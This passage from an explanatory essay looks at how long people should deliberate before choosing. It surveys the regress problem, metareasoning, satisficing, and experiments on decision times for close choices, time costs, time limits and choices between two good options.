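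Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group’s Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, gives a related argument that limited thinking is harder than unlimited thinking. Collins imagines that Charles Darwin has listed two reasons to marry and wonders whether to look for a third. To know whether the search is worthwhile, Darwin would need to know what the possible third reasons are and how each would affect his decision, which is more than he would need to know if he could search forever.

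To use the value-of-information formula, Darwin needs only to estimate how much his findings might change the comparison. He doesn't need to know in advance what he will find, just as a doctor can judge that a blood test is worth ordering without knowing its result.

Klein's regress does rule out one kind of optimiser, a chooser who must calculate how long each stage of thought should last before starting it. Such a chooser never starts, even though the total time required could be finite. If each stage of planning took a tenth as long as the stage it planned, ten minutes of choosing would need one minute of planning, six seconds of planning the plan and so on, for a total of about 11 minutes and 7 seconds. But no one can complete infinitely many steps, so a real chooser has to act at some point without having calculated whether to.

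An agent can still optimise, because it can follow the best rule without calculating it. Finding the rule of stopping after 39 comparisons at the latest took some algebra, but following it only takes counting. The agent could have got the rule from someone else or from habit. Finding a rule also takes less time per choice when the agent uses it often. If finding it takes an hour and the agent uses it for 1,000 choices, that adds less than four seconds to each.

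An agent can also learn by trial and error when to stop deliberating. Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer (2018), in *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes*, tested this with a canoe that moved back and forth on a screen. Participants had to judge which end it would reach. Each block of trials lasted a minute, so time spent on one trial left less for the others. Some trials, marked in advance by a cue, were hard and carried small rewards and penalties. The best strategy was to decide on little evidence in these trials and save time for the easy, valuable ones.

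Several participants did not learn this, even over 40 blocks. Of the ten models that Khodadadi and colleagues compared, the best one assumed that people adjusted their thresholds in response to rewards and time. In a second experiment without cues, a single closing threshold would have been best, but participants seem to have first tried to work out whether each trial was hard. So people can adjust a stopping rule with experience, but they don't reliably reach the best one through practice.

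### When a rough estimate is enough

An agent can also stop the regress by estimating roughly, because small mistakes about how long to think usually lose little. In the example where four comparisons were best, the expected benefit after subtracting their cost is $3.17. Making two comparisons instead lowers it by 11 cents, and making eight lowers it by 21 cents. An agent whose first guess is within a factor of two of the best number can therefore gain at most 21 cents by working out the exact number, and should skip the calculation if it would cost more than that. For the tie with an uncertainty of 10 cents, thinking at any stage can gain at most 4 cents, so the agent can choose after a glance.

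The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this approach in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treated each computation as an action, whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's final choice minus the loss caused by the delay. Calculating that value exactly could be harder than the original problem, so they proposed approximations, such as considering only the next step of computation. An agent that looks one step ahead needs little computation to decide whether to continue, but it can stop too soon when two more steps would change its choice and one would not.

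Others have looked for a stage at which the regress ends. As Thorstad explains, the economist Barton Lipman proved in 1991 that the sequence of problems can converge on a final one that includes every way of acting and deliberating open to the agent. The agent then does whatever is best in that problem. But reaching it typically takes uncountably many steps, so it is hard to see how a person with little time actually faces it. The proof is better evidence that an optimum is a coherent idea than that anyone could find one by working through the problems in order.

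Jon Elster proposed that the agent should stop at some stage and accept an option that is good enough, a strategy called satisficing. Someone booking a hotel might take the first room under $150 within five miles of a conference. Thorstad objects that satisficing raises further questions, such as where to set the standard and in what order to search, and that people often deliberate about these too. So the regress can continue, but it doesn't have to, because a traveller may already have a standard from earlier trips.

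Thorstad's own solution treats the choice and the deliberation behind it as separate problems, each with a best answer. A shopper who spends ten seconds on vinegar and buys the second-best bottle has made a slightly wrong purchase, but may have spent the right amount of time on it. If the shopper had found the best bottle after a thirty-minute search, the purchase would have been right but the search too long. Neither judgement requires the shopper to have solved an endless series of problems first. People may face only the first few stages, and can often handle them through feelings of confidence or doubt instead of calculation. This answers the objection that optimising is incoherent, but it does not tell a hesitant shopper when to stop.

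The replies are weakest when a choice is unfamiliar. A rough guess was good enough in the example because the agent had a fair idea of its own uncertainty. If it believed the options could differ by only about 10 cents when they could really differ by $10, it would pick at once and give up most of the $3.99. Someone choosing a first job has no past choices to learn from about how misleading a first impression can be. Gigerenzer (2004) argues that optimising is not feasible when a problem is unfamiliar and time is short. He adds that people may be able to optimise only by simplifying the problem, which can be like giving up chess to study noughts and crosses. The normal curve and the constant value of time are simplifications too, so a stopping rule that is optimal under them may work poorly for choosing a job. The applicant can start with something quick, such as a call to each employer,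 and look further if the answers are surprising, but they have to make the first call without knowing whether it will be worth the time.

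## Do people spend too long on close choices?

People take longer over close choices. In *The Allocation of Time in Decision-Making*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009) timed 712 people as they each made 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later, such as $54 today or $55 in 117 days. Each person had a one in six chance of receiving what they had chosen on one of the questions, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

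Chabris and colleagues calculated the value gap for each question by estimating how steeply people discounted delayed money. They assumed that a reward t days away is worth its face value divided by 1 + αt, and estimated one discount rate, α, for each of three groups of participants. In one group α was 0.006, which makes $55 in 117 days worth about $32 today, so taking $54 at once is an easy choice. At the same rate, $60 in 80 days is worth about $40.50 today, so it would be nearly equal in value to an immediate $40.

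Differences in value calculated this way explained about 54% of the variance in average decision time across questions. The figure rose to about 70% when the calculation allowed for people discounting small and large rewards at different rates. However, averaging over hundreds of people removes most of the noise in individual decisions, which was large. In one group, the mean decision time was 3.4 seconds, but one answer took 59 seconds.

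Chabris and colleagues conclude that people decide how long to think by weighing the benefits against the drawbacks, since more thought is more likely to change a close choice. But people also take longer over close comparisons that have little to do with worth. Chabris and colleagues mention early experiments in which people took longer to say which of two lines was longer when the lines were similar, and later experiments that found the same with pairs of numbers. So close choices may be slow simply because it takes longer to tell similar things apart.

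The link between closeness and decision time is strong enough that we can infer how close a choice was from how long it took. *Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) gives the example of Anne and Bob, who both turn down $25 today for $40 in two weeks. Anne decides in 5 seconds and Bob in 10, so Anne probably has the stronger preference for waiting.

An observer may be able to infer people's preferences from how long they take to answer two questions, without seeing their choices. Suppose Anne and Bob each take 5 seconds to choose between taking $25 and waiting for a later payment, and the second question raises the later payment to $50. If Anne now takes 6 seconds, the better offer has made her choice harder, so she was probably leaning towards the $25. If Bob takes 4 seconds, his choice has become easier, so he was probably leaning towards waiting.

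Konovalov and Krajbich tested the idea on four data sets of 30 to 61 people each, covering gambles, delayed payments and the division of money with a stranger. People took longest to decide when they were indifferent between the options, whether they had three seconds, ten seconds or unlimited time. Decision times alone were enough to estimate people's preferences, and the time someone took over a single gamble helped to predict how strongly they disliked losses in general. This works only if people decide in similar ways, since one person may take longer than another just because they read more slowly.

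When people met the same problem again a little later, they were more likely to reverse a choice that had taken them a long time. Someone who does not know the value gap beforehand cannot tell which deliberations will end in a reversal, even though those that do look like wasted effort.

### Why slow choices can be sensible

When two options are closer in value, a person loses less by picking the worse one, which is a reason to decide quickly. But the better option is also harder to identify, which can be a reason to think longer. *Risky Decisions and the Opportunity Cost of Time* (Hausfeld and Resnjanskij, 2018) models a rational chooser facing both effects and shows that either can be stronger.

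The earlier example of noisy comparisons roughly shows when each effect is stronger. Suppose a chooser knows the size of the gap but not which option is better. Each comparison has a standard deviation of $10 and costs 10 cents, and the chooser must decide in advance how many to make.

| Value gap | Best number of comparisons | Chance of taking the better option |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 | over 99.9% |
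| $20 | 2 | 99.8% |
| $10 | 5 | 99% |
| $5 | 6 | 89% |
| $2 | 1 | 58% |
| $1 | 0 | 50% |

As the gap falls from $50 to $5, the best number of comparisons rises from one to six. Below $5 it drops quickly, and at $1 the chooser should toss a coin. Thinking longer about a $5 gap than a $20 gap may therefore be a good use of time, but thinking even longer about a gap known to be only $1 is a waste.

The finding that people take longer over close choices is consistent with both good and bad use of time. It is also consistent with a chooser who never considers the value of their time, such as one with fixed boundaries in the drift-diffusion model. To find out whether people spend too long, an experimenter has to know what their time is worth.

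### Putting a price on time

Hausfeld and Resnjanskij set that price themselves. They asked 112 students at the University of Konstanz to make 180 choices between pairs of lotteries, with up to 15 seconds for each. In every round, the students had €3 in a "time account" and lost 0, 10, 30 or 100 cents of it for each second they took, depending on their group.

| Cost of a second | Mean decision time | Cost of a decision of mean length | Estimated chance of taking the better lottery |
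|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3.05 seconds | nothing | 71% |
| 10 cents | 1.77 seconds | 18 cents | 67% |
| 30 cents | 1.70 seconds | 51 cents | 67% |
| 100 cents | 1.30 seconds | €1.30 | 62% |

Here the better lottery is the one that suits the student's own attitude to risk, which Hausfeld and Resnjanskij estimated from the student's other choices. When time became expensive, the students chose faster and made more mistakes as a result. For a pair of lotteries with a typical gap, the estimated chance of taking the worse one rose from 24% when time was free to 35% when it cost 100 cents a second. The students' willingness to take risks did not change in any consistent way.

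The experiment also helps to explain why slow decisions are often bad. Across all the choices, each extra second was associated with a 1.4 percentage point lower chance of choosing the better lottery. Close choices take longer and are easier to get wrong, and the association almost disappeared once Hausfeld and Resnjanskij accounted for the estimated value gap. They had also assigned the price of time at random, so they could compare students who took more or less time only because of its price. In that comparison, more time led to fewer errors.

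The students still took longer when the lotteries were close in value. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij argue that neither this nor the errors in slow decisions shows that people are irrational. That seems right, but their evidence doesn't show whether the students stopped at the best time. Someone who takes twice as long as they should could cut that time by a third when the price rises and still take too long. Raising the price from 10 to 30 cents a second barely changed the students' decision times. They may have reacted more to having to pay at all than to the amount, or they may have had little time left to cut, since reading two lotteries and pressing a key takes about a second.

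### When a time limit helps

A more direct test is to make people stop sooner and see whether they do better. Krajbich, Oud and Fehr (2014) report in *Benefits of Neuroeconomic Modeling* that people consistently used their time inefficiently by spending it on choices where they were nearly indifferent. A simple time limit improved their results.

Doing better under a time limit is stronger evidence of wasted time than slowness alone. A limit only takes away the chance to continue, so it could not help people who were already stopping at the best moment. People it does help could have done better by choosing to stop sooner.

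The drift-diffusion example shows how large the benefit might be. Suppose a chooser faces equal numbers of choices with a $10 gap and a $1 gap, and uses the same fixed boundaries for both. A pair of choices, one of each kind, takes about 28 seconds and gains $5.23 over tossing a coin. If the chooser has to stop each choice after 10 seconds and take whichever option is ahead, the pair takes about 14 seconds and gains about $5.12. The limit hardly affects the $10 choices, most of which end sooner anyway, but it cuts short most of the $1 choices.

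In an hour filled with such choices, the limit would raise the total gain from about $670 to about $1,300. Someone with only two choices to make and nothing else to do would lose 11 cents under the limit. The limit helps only if the chooser's time is worth more than about $30 an hour.

A limit can therefore look good or bad depending on how the experimenter values the time it saves. Participants who enjoy choosing, or who take pride in getting every answer right, may have reasons to continue that their earnings do not reflect. The experimenter may also know more than the participants about how many close choices are coming. If so, the limit gives participants useful information as well as pressing them to stop, and they might have stopped sooner on their own if they had had that information.

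What people know about the gap seems to matter. In two experiments reported in *Optimal Allocation of Time in Risky Choices under Opportunity Costs* (2023), Olschewski, Mullett and Stewart had people rate lotteries and then choose between them, varying both the cost of time and what people knew about the gap beforehand. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that the boundaries should close only for a chooser who does not know the size of the gap.

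Like the students in Konstanz, people in these experiments responded to the cost of time. But when they knew nothing about the gap in advance, they stopped too late. This is compatible with the evidence from food choices that people's boundaries close over time, because the boundaries may close too slowly. Olschewski and colleagues suggest that people can be too eager to get the most out of each choice, and so neglect what else they could do with the time.

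The canoe experiment of Khodadadi and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since several participants never learned to hurry through the hard trials with small rewards. Together, these results make it likely that people spend too long on some close choices, at least when they have limited time for a series of them.

The time people lose this way outside the laboratory is harder to estimate. Ten wasted seconds on each of 20 small choices a day would add up to about 20 hours a year, a real but modest loss. Most people who complain of indecision mean longer episodes, such as spending three weekends choosing a sofa. Sofa shoppers may still learn something new on the third weekend by visiting another store, reading reviews or asking a friend, whereas someone comparing two lotteries in an experiment has all the facts on the screen from the start. Experiments on decisions that take a few seconds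 therefore cannot settle whether the third weekend is worthwhile.

### Choosing between two good things

Decision time depends on how good the options are overall, as well as on the value gap between them. People tend to choose faster between two delicious desserts than between two dull ones, even when the gap is the same.

Shevlin and Krajbich (2021), in *Attention as a source of variability in decision-making*, describe a 2018 study by Pirrone and colleagues in which rhesus monkeys chose between coloured squares that stood for different amounts of juice. When the two squares were identical, and so worth the same, the monkeys chose faster between two large amounts than between two small ones. People in the same study judged which of two grey patches was brighter, and when the patches were equal, they answered faster if both were bright.

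Others have found the effect in different settings. *Magnitude-sensitive reaction times reveal non-linear time costs in multi-alternative decision-making* reports it for people choosing among three equally bright patches. The effect also appears when the options are unequal. *Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards reveals the cost-structure* describes a way to change the value of both options while keeping the gap between them the same, and confirms that reaction time depends on the size of the rewards as well as the difference.

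One explanation is that waiting risks a bigger loss when the options are better. *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making* gives the examples of food that may spoil and rivals who may get to it first. If each second of delay brings a 1% chance of losing the food, the average loss per second is 10 cents when both options are worth $10 but only 1 cent when both are worth $1. It would then make sense for an animal to hurry when both options are good. This explanation works less well for the grey patches, because people have no obvious reason to hurry when both patches are brighter.

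Shevlin and Krajbich offer another explanation, based on where people look, for why choices between more valuable options are faster. In their model, an option counts for less while the chooser is looking at the other one. Suppose it then keeps only 30% of its value. If both options are worth 1, looking at either one produces evidence for it at a rate proportional to 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. If both are worth 5, the rate is proportional to 5 − 1.5, or 3.5. The running total of evidence therefore moves five times as fast toward whichever option the chooser is looking at, and it tends to reach a decision boundary sooner. The decision is faster even though the chooser needs just as much evidence and isn't trying to save time.

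Researchers often judge people's caution by fitting a model to their choices and decision times, but this can mislead them if the model ignores where people look. Shevlin and Krajbich simulated choosers with a model in which attention shifts between the options and the boundaries stay fixed, then fitted the standard drift-diffusion model, which leaves out attention. In the fitted results, the boundaries or the amount of noise seemed to change with the overall value of the options. A researcher with only those results could wrongly conclude that people chose to be less careful with good options, when shifts in attention had produced the pattern.

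The same mistake could affect claims that people's boundaries close too slowly, or that they close at all. Experiments that randomly vary the price of time are less prone to it. The students in Konstanz took less than half as long to answer when each second cost a euro, and measuring that difference doesn't require a model of how they decided.
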